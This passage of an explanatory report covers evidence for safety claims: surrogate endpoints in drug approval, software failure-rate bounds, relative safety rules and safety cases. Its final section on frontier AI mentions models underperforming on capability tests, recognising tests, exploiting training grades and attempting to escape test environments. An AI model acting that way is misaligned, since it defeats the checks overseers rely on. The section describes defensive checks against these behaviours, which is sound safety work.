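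The invented trial breaks the second condition if all 100 patients would have had the same surrogate value without treatment. Ten treated patients then have lower values than every untreated patient, even though the treated average is higher. A trial that measured only the surrogate could reveal this, but it could not test the first or third condition, because both involve the outcome that the surrogate was supposed to replace.

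A requirement that no patient's surrogate gets worse would also have stopped the treatment in the invented trial, but it would not guarantee that a treatment harms nobody. *On the Individual Surrogate Paradox* (2017) describes cases where the treatment worsens nobody's surrogate and improving the surrogate worsens nobody's outcome, but the treatment still harms some patients.

### Comparing effects across trials

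Another way to validate a surrogate is to ask how well it has predicted the results of past trials. For each trial that measured both, researchers estimate the treatment's effect on the surrogate, a, and its effect on the outcome, b. They then fit a line through the trials:

b = β₀ + β₁a + error.

Randomisation protects each trial's estimates of a and b from confounding. But each trial provides only one data point for fitting the line, however many patients it includes, so even a large collection of data may allow only a rough estimate of the line.

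Some surrogates do well on this test. *Individual and trial level surrogacy* examined progression-free survival (the time until the cancer grows or the patient dies) as a surrogate for overall survival in advanced colorectal cancer. The reduction in the risk of death was about 19 per cent smaller than the reduction in the risk of progression or death, so a drug that cut the risk of progression or death by 30 per cent would be expected to cut the risk of death by about 24 per cent.

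In this analysis, a drug had to reduce the surrogate risk by at least 14 per cent before any survival benefit could be predicted with confidence. This minimum is called the surrogate threshold effect. It plays the same role as the 2ε margin in the uniform-error bound, but it comes from prediction errors measured in past trials rather than from a limit that must hold for every possible drug. At the threshold, the expected reduction in deaths is about 11 per cent, so the uncertainty in the prediction must be about as large. The analysis concludes that the surrogate is acceptable, although one trial with a large effect strongly influenced the result in advanced disease.

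The line describes the drugs in those trials. A drug that works differently may have other side effects, or may change the outcome without changing the surrogate much, and the old prediction errors give no information about either. Similarly, Prentice wrote in 1989 that blood pressure might serve as a surrogate for heart disease when comparing blood-pressure drugs, but probably not when comparing cholesterol drugs. Researchers therefore need outcome trials for each new class of drug before they can rely on the surrogate for later members of that class.

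A change of drug class can also make a surrogate understate a drug's benefit. Harpreet Singh, a former cancer-drug official at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), said in BioSpace's *FDA’s ‘Conundrum’* that immunotherapy as a class was not suited to short-term measures such as tumour response and progression-free survival. Screening drugs by those measures could reject one that prolongs life.

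### The record of accelerated approval

Since 1992, the FDA's accelerated approval program has allowed companies to sell a drug for a serious condition if its effect on a surrogate is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to test whether patients do benefit. If the trial succeeds, the FDA converts the approval to a regular one, and if it fails, the FDA may withdraw the approval.

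Two recent studies followed cancer drugs through this process. They count indications, meaning approved uses, because one drug can have several.

| | Tibau, Hwang and colleagues (2025) | Naci, Shahzad and colleagues (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Approvals granted | 1992 to 2022 | 2012 to 2020 |
| Indications | 166 | 90 |
| Converted to regular approval | 102 (61%) | 51 (57%) |
| Withdrawn | 30 (18%) | 16 (18%) |
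| Still awaiting a decision | 34 (20%) | 23 (26%) |
| Survival benefit shown | 34 of the 102 converted | 27 of all 90 |

The other drugs may still be useful. Among the 90 indications in Naci and colleagues' study, the effect on survival was unknown for 33, and trials had found no survival benefit for 30. Drugs can also help patients without prolonging life. On a European scale that accounts for quality of life and side effects, Tibau and colleagues rated 46 of 98 confirmatory trials as showing a high benefit and 23 as showing a low one.

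Conversion is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the confirmatory trial may also use a surrogate. AACR's *Accelerated Approval of Cancer Drugs* reports that in an earlier group of 48 conversions, 44 per cent were based on progression-free survival and 40 per cent on overall survival. Surrogates are also used outside accelerated approval. *Researchers concerned by underutilization of accelerated approval in oncology* (Al-Faruque, 2026) describes a study which found that most adult cancer approvals over the past two decades were regular approvals for expanded uses, based on surrogates.

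Some drugs given accelerated approval may have done harm. Oxbryta, a drug for sickle cell disease, received this approval in November 2019. Pfizer withdrew it in September 2024 after new data showed more deaths and complications among treated patients, according to BioSpace's *5 Accelerated Approvals Gone Wrong*.

The case for accepting these risks is that people also die when drugs are delayed. Tibau and colleagues say the programme has brought important drugs to patients about three years sooner. Naci and colleagues estimated that early access had added 76,164 years of life by the end of 2022, or about five months per person, among 178,708 people covered by Medicare, the US health insurance programme for older adults. Three of the 90 indications, all for melanoma or lung cancer, produced 68 per cent of the gain, while 41 produced none and four were associated with a loss.

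Naci and colleagues counted no gain for drugs without survival data, which may make their estimate of the total too low. When insurance records did not show which of a drug's several uses a patient was taking it for, the researchers assigned it to a use with a survival benefit, which may make the estimate too high.

*Real-World Clinical Oncology Outcomes Associated with the Accelerated Approval Pathway* (To, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) also found better outcomes than with existing treatments for most of the drugs studied, all for solid tumours. This is weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide, since patients who receive a new drug may differ from those who don't. The team included researchers from Genentech, which sells cancer drugs.

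The length of early access matters as much as how often the surrogate is right. Tibau and colleagues found that drugs with a confirmed survival benefit converted to regular approval after a median of 2.2 years, compared with 3.7 years for other converted drugs, so the less useful drugs spent longer on the market without confirmation. In breast cancer, Naci and colleagues estimate that 31,245 patients gained a total of 1,648 years of life, or about 19 days each, at an extra cost of $7.4 billion. Across all cancers, early access cost Medicare about $263,000 per year of life gained. Limiting early access to 17 months, the median length of a confirmatory trial, would have reduced this to about $179,000.

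In two decisions in 2026, the FDA questioned whether improving a surrogate outcome benefits patients. One was its February rejection of bitopertin, a drug for a rare disease that makes sunlight painful. The drug had reduced the level of the substance that causes the pain by 40 per cent, but the trials found no evidence that patients with lower levels tolerated the sun better, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA rejects Disc's rare disease drug despite commissioner's voucher*. A larger trial is measuring sun exposure directly.

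In November the FDA declined to approve ivonescimab for a type of lung cancer. BioSpace's *Summit’s ivonescimab optimism meets FDA scrutiny* explains that the drug had improved progression-free survival, but that the FDA considered the gain modest given the added risks. Median survival was 16.8 months with the drug and 14.0 months without it, a difference that missed the trial's threshold for statistical significance. The drug may still prolong life, but if so, patients will have to wait for another trial to show it.

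## Failure-rate requirements and the rule of being no worse than before

Most drug trials compare a drug with a placebo or an older treatment, and the drug can be approved if it does better. Engineers who build flight-control computers or reactor shutdown systems usually have to show instead that dangerous failures are rarer than an absolute limit under stated operating conditions. A gate that only compares versions cannot show that a system meets such a limit.

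### Limits on dangerous failures

In civil aviation, the limit for a failure that could destroy the aircraft is one in a billion (10⁻⁹) per flight hour. Engineers analyse every function to decide how critical it is. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) gives flight control as an example of a function that must meet this limit.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, has four safety integrity levels. It uses failures per demand as the measure for systems that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown, and failures per hour for systems that act often or continuously.

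| Integrity level | Dangerous failures per demand | Dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10⁻² to 10⁻¹ | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| 2 | 10⁻³ to 10⁻² | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| 3 | 10⁻⁴ to 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| 4 | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

These figures apply to a whole safety function. For the software inside it, the standards mostly regulate the development process. Under DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, developers must trace each requirement through to code and tests, and the amount of checking grows with the severity of a possible failure. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the standard gives no guidance on predicting reliability from development data because its writers had no confidence in the available methods. IEC 62304, for medical software, also regulates the process, and IEC 61508 prescribes development techniques for each level. IEC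 61508 highly recommends statistical testing at level 4, but states that such tests can hardly demonstrate extremely low failure rates.

In *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability*, Ashmore (2014) argues that measuring software reliability is possible in some cases but not practical in all of them, so standards are unlikely to require it. Developers who only follow the standard may then miss chances to reduce risk.

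The process standards have a good record. Levy and Perl say that no recorded crash of a commercial aircraft has resulted from a failure in software certified under DO-178. However, "failure" here means a departure from the requirements. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, a sensor gave a wrong reading and the flight-control software pushed the nose down. Its designers had specified that it should do this in response to a single sensor.

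### Three billion hours without a failure

Suppose a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for t hours without failing is e^(−λt), which drops to 5 per cent when λt = ln 20, or about 3. A failure-free run of t hours therefore gives

95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate ≈ 3 / t.

For a system that acts on demand, n demands without a failure give an upper bound of about 3/n on the failure rate. If the true rate were higher than that, a run of n demands without a failure would happen less than one time in 20.

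To support a claim of 10⁻⁹ failures per hour, the system must run for about 3 billion hours, or 340,000 years, without failing. A thousand copies running continuously would need 340 years. A single failure in t hours raises the bound to about 4.7/t, and if engineers fix the fault, they have a new program and must restart the count of failure-free hours. A perfect program would need just as long a test, because the testers don't know it is perfect.

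Systems that act only on rare demands are easier to test, since engineers can simulate many demands quickly. Reaching the upper end of integrity level 4 takes about 30,000 demands without a failure. Littlewood's *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability* gives a requirement of 10⁻³ failures per demand for the protection software at the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, and 3,000 demands without a failure would support that. Littlewood concludes that people can scientifically justify only relatively modest claims about reliability.

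Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, show that two apparent shortcuts fail. The first is to extrapolate from how quickly failures become rarer as programmers fix bugs. In an earlier experiment, one program's failure probability fell from 0.98 to 0.0008 per input as programmers removed six bugs. Butler and Finelli fitted a trend to these figures and estimated that programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ in a ten-hour flight, with ten inputs a second. Finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Estimates for the experiment's six programs ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. They all assume that the trend continues far beyond the data, which nobody could check.

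The other shortcut is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and take the majority result. If each version fails independently on one run in a million, two fail together on about three runs in a trillion, or about 10⁻⁸ failures per hour at one run per second. Without independence, the rate could be anywhere from zero to about 10⁻² failures per hour, which is Butler and Finelli's rough upper limit.

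Programmers may make the same mistakes, especially on the hardest parts of a task. Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, and joint failures were much more common than they would be if the versions failed independently. Independence is harder to test when the programs are better. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and joint failures occur once in 10 million hours. A test lasting 100 years would probably show no joint failures. Someone who took this as evidence of independence would calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, when the true rate is more than 300 times higher.

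Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, also concluded that failure-free testing alone cannot establish such low rates in a feasible time. A Bayesian calculation supports this conclusion. If all failure rates seem equally plausible before the test, a system that has run for t hours without failure has a probability of t / (t + s) of surviving another s hours. After 1,000 hours without failure, it therefore has an even chance of failing in the next 1,000.

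### Evidence from outside the test

One reply is to add a simple backup. Suppose a complex main channel fails on one demand in 10,000, and the backup is simple enough that it may have no faults. If there is a 1 per cent chance that the backup has any fault, the probability that both fail on a demand is at most 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁶. This calculation requires the main channel's failure rate to be known, but it doesn't require the two channels to fail independently, because a fault-free backup never fails. In practice both numbers are estimates, and a misunderstanding about what the system should do could make both too low. Popov's *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system* scrutinises assessments that rely on one channel probably being perfect.

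Another reply is to use what engineers already know before testing starts. Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019) point out that estimates of the mileage needed to test self-driving cars ignored this knowledge, though it could help greatly if the design gives strong grounds for expecting safety. But ordinary Bayesian methods require a probability for every possible failure rate, and few people can justify so much detail. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only one or two beliefs about the failure rate. It then considers every full set of probabilities consistent with those beliefs and uses the one that gives the worst result.

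*Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) gives the example of developers who are 90 per cent confident that a self-driving car's rate of fatal events is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per mile. They want to be 95 per cent confident that it is at most 10⁻⁸, roughly the average for human drivers in the United States. In the worst case that fits their belief, the rate is 10⁻¹⁰ with probability 0.9 and just above 10⁻⁸ with probability 0.1. The developers start with odds of 9 to 1 in the car's favour and need odds of 19 to 1. Reaching those odds takes 75.5 million miles without a fatal event, compared with about 300 million under the 3/t rule.

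The saving is large, but it would not make the aircraft requirement testable. Even if engineers began with 90 per cent confidence that the failure rate was 100 times better than required, they would still need about 755 million failure-free hours to show a rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour. For a million hours to be enough, they would have to be 94.995 per cent confident before the test began. Nearly all the support for the claim would then come from the design evidence rather than the test.

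In a set of slides, Strigini (2025) explains why regulators are right to ask for evidence that would be superfluous if the main claim were certain. Suppose an assessor is 99 per cent sure that a system fails on at most one mission in 10 million. If nothing is known about the other 1 per cent, the system might fail every time, so the risk on the first mission could be as high as 1 per cent. If separate evidence shows that the system fails on at most one mission in 10,000 even if the main claim is wrong, the risk is at most about one in 900,000. The extra evidence matters most at the start, because a run of safe missions would later rule out the highest failure rates.

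### At least as good as the existing system

Some regulators use a relative rule, which avoids choosing an acceptable number. French railways follow the principle of *globalement au moins aussi bon* (GAMAB), or "globally at least as good", which requires a new or changed system to be at least as safe overall as the existing one. *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* (Littlewood, Salako and colleagues, 2020) compares this with the 510(k) route for approving medical devices in the United States, under which a manufacturer shows that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market.

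For self-driving cars, the existing system is human driving. In 2017 a German government ethics commission said that regulators should license automated vehicles only if they are expected to cause less harm than human drivers, which it called a positive balance of risks. Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, safety principles must instead aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers".

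Average and careful drivers are different baselines, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. If careful drivers had half the average rate of fatal events, a car would need about 600 million miles without one, instead of 300 million, to show with 95 per cent confidence that it matched them. Regulators would also have to estimate the careful drivers' rate, but ordinary crash statistics don't separate careful drivers from the rest.

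A relative rule can guarantee only as much safety as the baseline already has. If the old system fails on one demand in 1,000, a replacement with the same failure rate satisfies the rule even if the plant needs one in 10,000. If the old system is unusually safe, the rule can require its replacement to be safer than the application needs. If each replacement becomes the baseline for the next, small tolerated losses can add up, as in bio-creep.

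The word "globally" also matters, because it lets an improvement in one hazard pay for a deterioration in another. In this invented railway, the figures are deaths per billion journeys:

| Hazard | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions | 6 | 2 |
| Derailments | 3 | 3 |
| Accidents at doors and platforms | 1 | 4 |
| Total | 10 | 9 |

The new system passes, although deaths at doors and platforms are four times as common. Those deaths may fall mainly on older and disabled passengers, who gain less from the change than others. Similarly, a positive risk balance could allow more deaths among cyclists if enough car passengers survived. Regulators could apply the rule to each hazard separately, as ESCROW's gate does for categories of tasks, but they would then reject this railway even though it saves lives overall. They also have to decide whether to count deaths per journey or in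 total. If traffic doubled, deaths would rise from 10 on the old railway to 18 on the new one, even though each passenger would be safer.

A relative rule still requires testing, and each software update raises the question of safety again. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, say that repeating substantial tests for each new version seems unaffordable. Developers would therefore like to use the old version's record as evidence for the new one.

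### A replacement believed to be better

Salako and colleagues explain that IEC 61508 lets developers use a record of past operation only if it comes from an identical system in identical conditions. They think this rule discards useful evidence, because small changes rarely make a system much less reliable. However, it is hard to decide how much weight to give the old record after a change.

Littlewood and colleagues answer this by treating "the new system is no worse than the old one" as a claim that may be false. An assessor gives a confidence level for that claim and another for the old system's record, and conservative Bayesian inference finds the worst result consistent with both. Suppose the assessor is 99 per cent sure that the old system fails on at most one demand in 1,000, and 90 per cent sure that the new one is no worse. Both claims are true with probability at least 0.89. In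 the worst case, the new system then fails on one demand in 1,000, and if either claim is false it fails every time. The expected failure probability is

0.89 × 0.001 + 0.11 × 1 = 0.111.

Clean tests of the new system reduce this quickly, because a system that fails every time would fail the first test:

| Clean tests of the new system | Highest expected failure probability |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.111 |
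| 10 | 0.0051 |
| 1,000 | 0.00104 |
| 10,000 | 0.00100 |

Even when the old system has a good record, a fairly strong argument that the new system is better is therefore worth little until someone tests the new system. After 1,000 tests, the assessor can claim almost as much as the old system's record supports. Further tests barely help, because the stated beliefs include no claim that either system could have a failure rate below one in 1,000.

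This floor exists because the method is conservative, and the tests are stronger evidence than the floor suggests. By the 3/n rule, 10,000 clean tests alone give a 95 per cent upper bound of 0.0003. The floor disappears if the assessor can also justify some confidence that the old system has no dangerous faults. With 50 per cent confidence in that, and the other beliefs unchanged, the worst-case figure falls to 0.00036 after 1,000 clean tests and 0.000037 after 10,000.

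Littlewood and colleagues also warn that a calculation that looks cautious can underestimate the risk. An assessor who is certain that the new system is no worse than the old one might start from the old system's full range of plausible failure rates, expecting a pessimistic result. In one of their examples, this gives a failure probability of 0.9 × 10⁻⁵ after 100,000 tests without a failure, about a third of the worst-case value of 2.6 × 10⁻⁵.

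This happens because an improvement can make a bad system harder to detect. A system that fails on one demand in 100 would almost certainly fail during the tests, so a clean run rules it out. If an improvement reduced its failure rate to one in 100,000, the system would have a good chance of passing every test. A clean run would then be weaker evidence that the failure rate was even lower than that.

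### Why a longer record can weaken the claim

Salako and colleagues describe several common kinds of evidence for an improvement, each with its own reason for doubt. Better development methods should make a team's systems more reliable in general, but this one may be an exception. Bug fixes sometimes introduce new bugs. Adding an independent monitor that can only trigger a safe action gives a stronger argument, because the new system should fail only where the old one would also have failed. Added safety equipment has occasionally made a system less safe, though. The frequency of such exceptions in past projects can suggest how much doubt to allow.

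The same mathematics applies when the surroundings change instead of the system. In Salako and colleagues' example, a company has tested a self-driving car in city A and wants to use it in city B. It is 90 per cent confident that the rate of fatal events is at most 10⁻¹⁰ per mile in each city, and 95 per cent confident that the rate in B is no higher than in A. It also assumes that no car could have a rate below 10⁻¹⁵. The table shows how many miles without a fatal event their formula requires in B for 95 per cent confidence that the rate there is at most 10⁻⁸.

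| Clean miles in city A | Clean miles needed in city B |
|---|---|
| Hardly any | 81 million |
| 100 million | 44 million |
| 460 million | 17 million |
| 1 billion | 21 million |
| 10 billion | 112 million |

If the company ignored city A, it would need 75.5 million miles in B. A good record in A can reduce this by more than three quarters, but beyond 460 million miles there, more safe driving in A increases the miles required in B.

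The worst case combines four possibilities. The car may have a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ in both cities (probability 0.85), a rate just above 10⁻⁸ in both (0.05), or a rate of 10⁻¹⁵ in A but just above 10⁻⁸ in B (0.05). The remaining 0.05 goes to a car that always crashes in A, which the first clean mile rules out. Clean miles in A help at first because they are strong evidence against a car that is dangerous in both cities. But even a car with a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ would have one fatal event, on average, in 10 billion miles. A clean record of that length therefore makes it more plausible that the car is almost perfect in A but dangerous in B, relative to its being very good in both.

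We would not usually expect more safe driving in A to make a car more suspect in B. The result arises because the company has not stated that a car that is almost perfect in A is unlikely to be dangerous in B, so its beliefs leave that worst case open. If the company has evidence for such a link, it can add the link to its assumptions and need fewer miles. Salako and colleagues say that assessors must choose assumptions from the evidence alone, and call it unethical and dangerous to pick the ones that give the most favourable answer.

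### Certifying a neural network by sampling

Levy and Perl want to return to an absolute limit for AI systems. They argue that the European Union's AI Act and the main American risk framework require developers to assess and manage risk, but set no maximum failure rate and no method for checking it. They propose that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and the range of conditions that the certificate covers. The developer would then use two existing statistical tools, RoMA and gRoMA, to test whether the system meets the limit. The tools need only the system's outputs, so the developer can keep the model's internal workings private.

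Levy and Perl illustrate this with a car's automatic braking system, which has to recognise pedestrians:

1. The tester samples images of pedestrians that the network already classifies correctly.
2. RoMA makes many random variations of each image, for example by adding glare, lens scratches or sensor noise. For each variation it records the network's confidence in the most likely wrong answer.
3. If these confidence scores follow a normal distribution, if necessary after a transformation, RoMA uses the normal curve to calculate how often a variation would cause an error.
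4. gRoMA averages the results over all the images and adds a margin for sampling error. The network passes if the total is no more than δ.

The certificate therefore covers only errors caused by limited variations of images that the network would otherwise get right. If the network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in clear, undistorted images, the first step removes the images with missed pedestrians, so the certificate doesn't count those errors. The certificate also excludes deliberate attacks and conditions outside the agreed range.

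Levy and Perl set δ at 10⁻⁹ per operating hour, but the procedure estimates a probability per image. A camera that takes ten images a second produces 36,000 an hour, so 10⁻⁹ errors per image would mean about 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ errors per hour. Someone would then have to work out how many of these errors lead to a missed braking.

The sampling margin is a larger obstacle. Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which they say lets developers calculate the required sample size in advance, but they give no figure. For δ = 10⁻⁹ and 99 per cent confidence, the sample is at least 2.3 × 10¹⁸ images, which would take about 73,000 years to process at a million images per second. A direct test with no failures would need only about 4.6 billion images. Hoeffding's inequality is very inefficient for rare events because its margin depends on the range of possible values, here 0 to 1, and does not shrink when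 nearly all the values are close to zero.

The normal curve lets RoMA estimate rare errors from far fewer variations than it would take to observe them, but only if the extreme tail is also normal. Testing an ordinary sample for normality gives little evidence about one-in-a-billion events. RoMA's estimates came within one percentage point of exact counts for small aircraft-collision networks, and one estimate was off by 0.17 points in a test with typing errors in text. That accuracy is good for error rates of a few per cent, but 0.17 percentage points is 1.7 million times as large as 10⁻⁹. Levy and Perl call the braking example a proof of concept and report no measured failure rate for it.

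The proposal has an advantage over a relative rule for systems that change often. A developer who updates the network must test it again against the same δ, so a series of small losses cannot lower the standard. Levy and Perl also require the authority to state the acceptable risk publicly before testing, which keeps that judgement separate from the developer's measurements.

Both the sampling and the final figure depend on the tested cases resembling those in use. Suppose a network fails on one image in a million in ordinary light and one in 10,000 in strong glare. If 1 per cent of test images contain glare, the measured failure rate is about 2 in a million. If 5 per cent of images on the road contain glare, the real rate is about 6 in a million, although the network and the limits of the certified range are unchanged. For language models, the mix of cases can differ from person to person,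 so *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models* (2026) treats reliability as specific to the user.

Levy and Perl acknowledge that a material shift in conditions invalidates the certified rate. They suggest a monitor that detects when the car has left the certified range and brings it to a safe state. The monitor could detect weather that no test covered, but it might miss a rise in the share of images with glare from 1 to 5 per cent, because each image would still be within the range.

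## Safety cases and the approval of updated systems

Engineers rarely have one test that settles whether a system is safe, so they combine several kinds of evidence in a safety case. The UK AI Safety Institute defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use in a particular environment. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, uses this definition in its own safety-case sketches. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) examines how this practice, which comes from safety-critical industries, should be applied to the most capable AI systems.

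A safety case starts from a top claim, such as "this car's automatic brake is acceptably safe on the roads where it will operate". Developers divide this claim into sub-claims that they can support separately with tests, proofs, inspections or operating records. They must also argue that the sub-claims together establish the top claim.

A safety case needs an argument, however much evidence it contains. The public inquiry into the loss of a British Nimrod military aircraft in Afghanistan stressed that the argument comes first. Harbottle, who was an army helicopter pilot at the time, recalls the reforms that followed in *Building safety and risk*, and says that safety in the sector had been largely a paperwork exercise.

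### An update to an automatic brake

Suppose a car's automatic brake uses a neural network to detect pedestrians. The manufacturer retrains the network, and a gate compares the new version with the approved one on 20,000 recorded scenes. It accepts the update if the total number of errors does not rise. The figures are invented:

| Recorded scenes | Number | Errors, old version | Errors, new version |
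|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian ahead, day | 9,000 | 45 | 27 |
| Pedestrian ahead, night | 1,000 | 55 | 65 |
| Nobody ahead | 10,000 | 20 | 26 |
| Total | 20,000 | 120 | 118 |

The total falls by two, so the gate accepts the update. This supports the sub-claim that the measured score did not fall. The safety case needs five more sub-claims, each with its own evidence:

1. The score is valid. Suppose the scorer counts a pedestrian as detected if the network finds them at any point in the scene. If the new version finds the same people 0.4 seconds later, its score is unchanged, but a car at 50 km/h travels another 5.6 metres before braking. The manufacturer could check this by measuring stopping distances on a test track.
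2. The test scenes resemble real driving. One in ten of the pedestrian scenes is at night, and the share of pedestrians missed falls from 1.00 to 0.92 per cent. If three in ten real encounters happen at night, the share rises from 2.00 to 2.16 per cent. Records of when and where cars meet pedestrians would show which mix is right.
3. No listed hazard has become worse. The new version brakes more often when nobody is ahead, and another car may then hit it from behind. A separate condition for each hazard would have stopped this update. At night, the new version also misses at least ten pedestrians that the old one detected, and only a case-by-case comparison would show who they are.
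4. The new version is good enough. If the requirement is to miss no more than one pedestrian in 1,000, both versions fail by a wide margin.
5. The scorer works. Labels may be wrong, or the test scenes may have leaked into the training data. The manufacturer can restrict access to the scenes and plant known errors in the results. If the scorer finds all 50 planted errors, it probably misses no more than about 6 per cent of similar ones (the 95 per cent upper bound).

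If the manufacturer could show directly that the new version meets the requirement in real use, the safety case would not need the gate's result. The gate is useful when the old version has a long operating record of meeting the requirement and it would be expensive to build up the same record for the new version. The gate's result supports the claim that the new version is no worse in use only if the score is valid, the test conditions are realistic and the scorer works.

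Doubts about the sub-claims also add up. An assessor who is 95 per cent sure of each of the six, and knows nothing about how the doubts are related, can be only 70 per cent sure that all six are true.

### Safety cases that update automatically

Assembling this evidence by hand is slow if developers release a new version every week. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes storing each safety claim as a software-readable record of the property, the metric, its value, the test conditions and the evidence. A cryptographic fingerprint links the record to the exact version of the component. When developers combine or change components, fixed rules determine the new values, and a gate blocks any release that violates the safety policy.

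The policy uses absolute thresholds, such as a score above 0.95 for resistance to attempts to bypass the model's safeguards. The safety case can be no more reliable than the rules that combine the values. In Zhao's example, a chatbot answers questions about 8,000 documents with a factual accuracy of 0.95, and its developers add 2,000 documents on which its accuracy is 0.80. The rule weights the two accuracies by number of documents and gives an average of 0.92. If half of users' questions concern the new documents, the average accuracy across users' questions is 0.875.

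Another rule gives two models that vote together the lower of their two robustness scores. This can be too optimistic, although Zhao calls the rule conservative. If the models handle 80 and 60 per cent of attacks correctly, and a disagreement counts as a failure, the pair might succeed on only 40 per cent of attacks, rather than the 60 per cent the rule gives.

The system also monitors the chatbot after release. In the example, the factual error rate rises from 2 to 5 per cent, probably because users have started asking about topics that the documents cover poorly. The policy sets a limit of 3 per cent, and the system restores the previous version if the rate exceeds 4 per cent. This makes sense if the update caused the errors, but if the questions changed, the old version may do just as badly or worse. Zhao acknowledges that the method works best for evidence that is certain and easy to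 quantify, and suggests requiring signed expert reviews for matters such as ethics.

### How current rules treat updates

Under a US law passed in December 2022, a medical device manufacturer can submit a predetermined change control plan to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) with its device and later make the planned changes without a new application. FDA guidance from December 2024 on devices that use AI divides the plan into three parts: a description of the changes, a protocol for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

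The FDA applies both a relative and an absolute standard. The impact assessment compares the changed device with the original and considers the combined effect of all the changes, while the protocol has to keep the device safe and effective. The law also limits bio-creep by preventing manufacturers from using a version updated under the plan as the comparison for a later device.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) reissued its concept paper on machine learning in March 2024 as guidance for applicants. Under this guidance, a machine-learning component has to meet absolute performance requirements, which come from the safety assessment of the larger system. The applicant has to show that the trained model meets them throughout a defined range of operating conditions. The guidance does not cover models that keep learning in service. A retrained model counts as a design change,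 and the applicant has to show that the changed design still meets the certification requirements.

ISO/PAS 8800, a specification for AI in road vehicles published in December 2024, is the most relevant document for the automatic brake. It also uses absolute requirements but sets no general accuracy figure. Developers derive safety requirements for their own AI component and argue, with evidence, that the component meets them. A gate's result can be part of this evidence but cannot replace the requirements. The specification also covers training data, monitoring in operation and confidence in software tools, so it addresses several of the sub-claims that the gate leaves open.

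The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. This standard is absolute, but the Act sets no numerical threshold. Providers must state the system's accuracy and the metrics used in the instructions for use, but a good score on a stated metric does not by itself prove that the system's accuracy is appropriate.

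Under the Act, an update is a substantial modification if it changes the system's intended purpose, or if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance. A substantially modified system needs a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, changes that the provider specified and documented in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications. Cars and aircraft come mainly under their own approval laws, so these provisions would not directly govern the braking update.

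Streetsblog USA's *Driverless Cars Could Save Tens of Thousands of Lives* (2026) describes a stricter relative rule for self-driving cars, proposed by the campaign group Families for Safe Streets. The cars would have to be at least ten times safer than human drivers on average, and no worse than human drivers in any set of conditions in which they are approved to drive. A manufacturer could not use good results on motorways to make up for dangerous driving in cities. But regulators would need enough data for each set of conditions, and fatal crashes are rare even when data from all conditions are combined.

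### Safety cases for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, set out four types of argument that such a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe:

- The model lacks the ability to cause one.
- Controls around the model would prevent it.
- The model could cause one but is trustworthy.
- Credible AI advisers judge it to be safe.

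In practice, all four rely partly on proxies. Low scores on capability tests stand in for a lack of ability, but a model may do worse on a test than it could in use. Failed attempts to get past the controls stand in for the claim that no attempt would succeed. Good behaviour in tests stands in for trustworthiness, and past accuracy stands in for an adviser's reliability on new questions.

The required level of safety is also unsettled. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines "safe enough" as posing no unacceptable risk, which leaves open how much risk is acceptable. In *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks*, Kasirzadeh (2024) found that the numerical thresholds in the first version of Anthropic's safety framework lacked rigorous justification.

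In September 2026 OpenAI proposed guidelines for the reinforcement learning stage of development. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it will be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

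The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* and IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* describe the proposed checks. The table matches them to claims that a safety case for training would need:

| Claim | Proxy for it | Proposed check |
|---|---|---|
| The model behaves as intended | Scores on alignment tests | Track how often the model recognises a test, and block the run above a set level |
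| Training does not reward cheating | Automatic grades for training tasks | Review the training data, penalise exploits, and trace any data or grades that a misaligned model produced |
| The model cannot escape its test environment | Failed escape attempts | Repeat the attempts with versions of the model from current training runs |
| People will notice and stop harmful actions | Alerts from a monitor | Keep records that nobody can alter, and pause the run if nobody responds to an urgent alert in time |

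Tracing the grades a misaligned model gave helps check the scorer's integrity, because a bad grader can affect every later model trained on its grades. Several senior managers would also review the safety case, and any one of them could veto the run.

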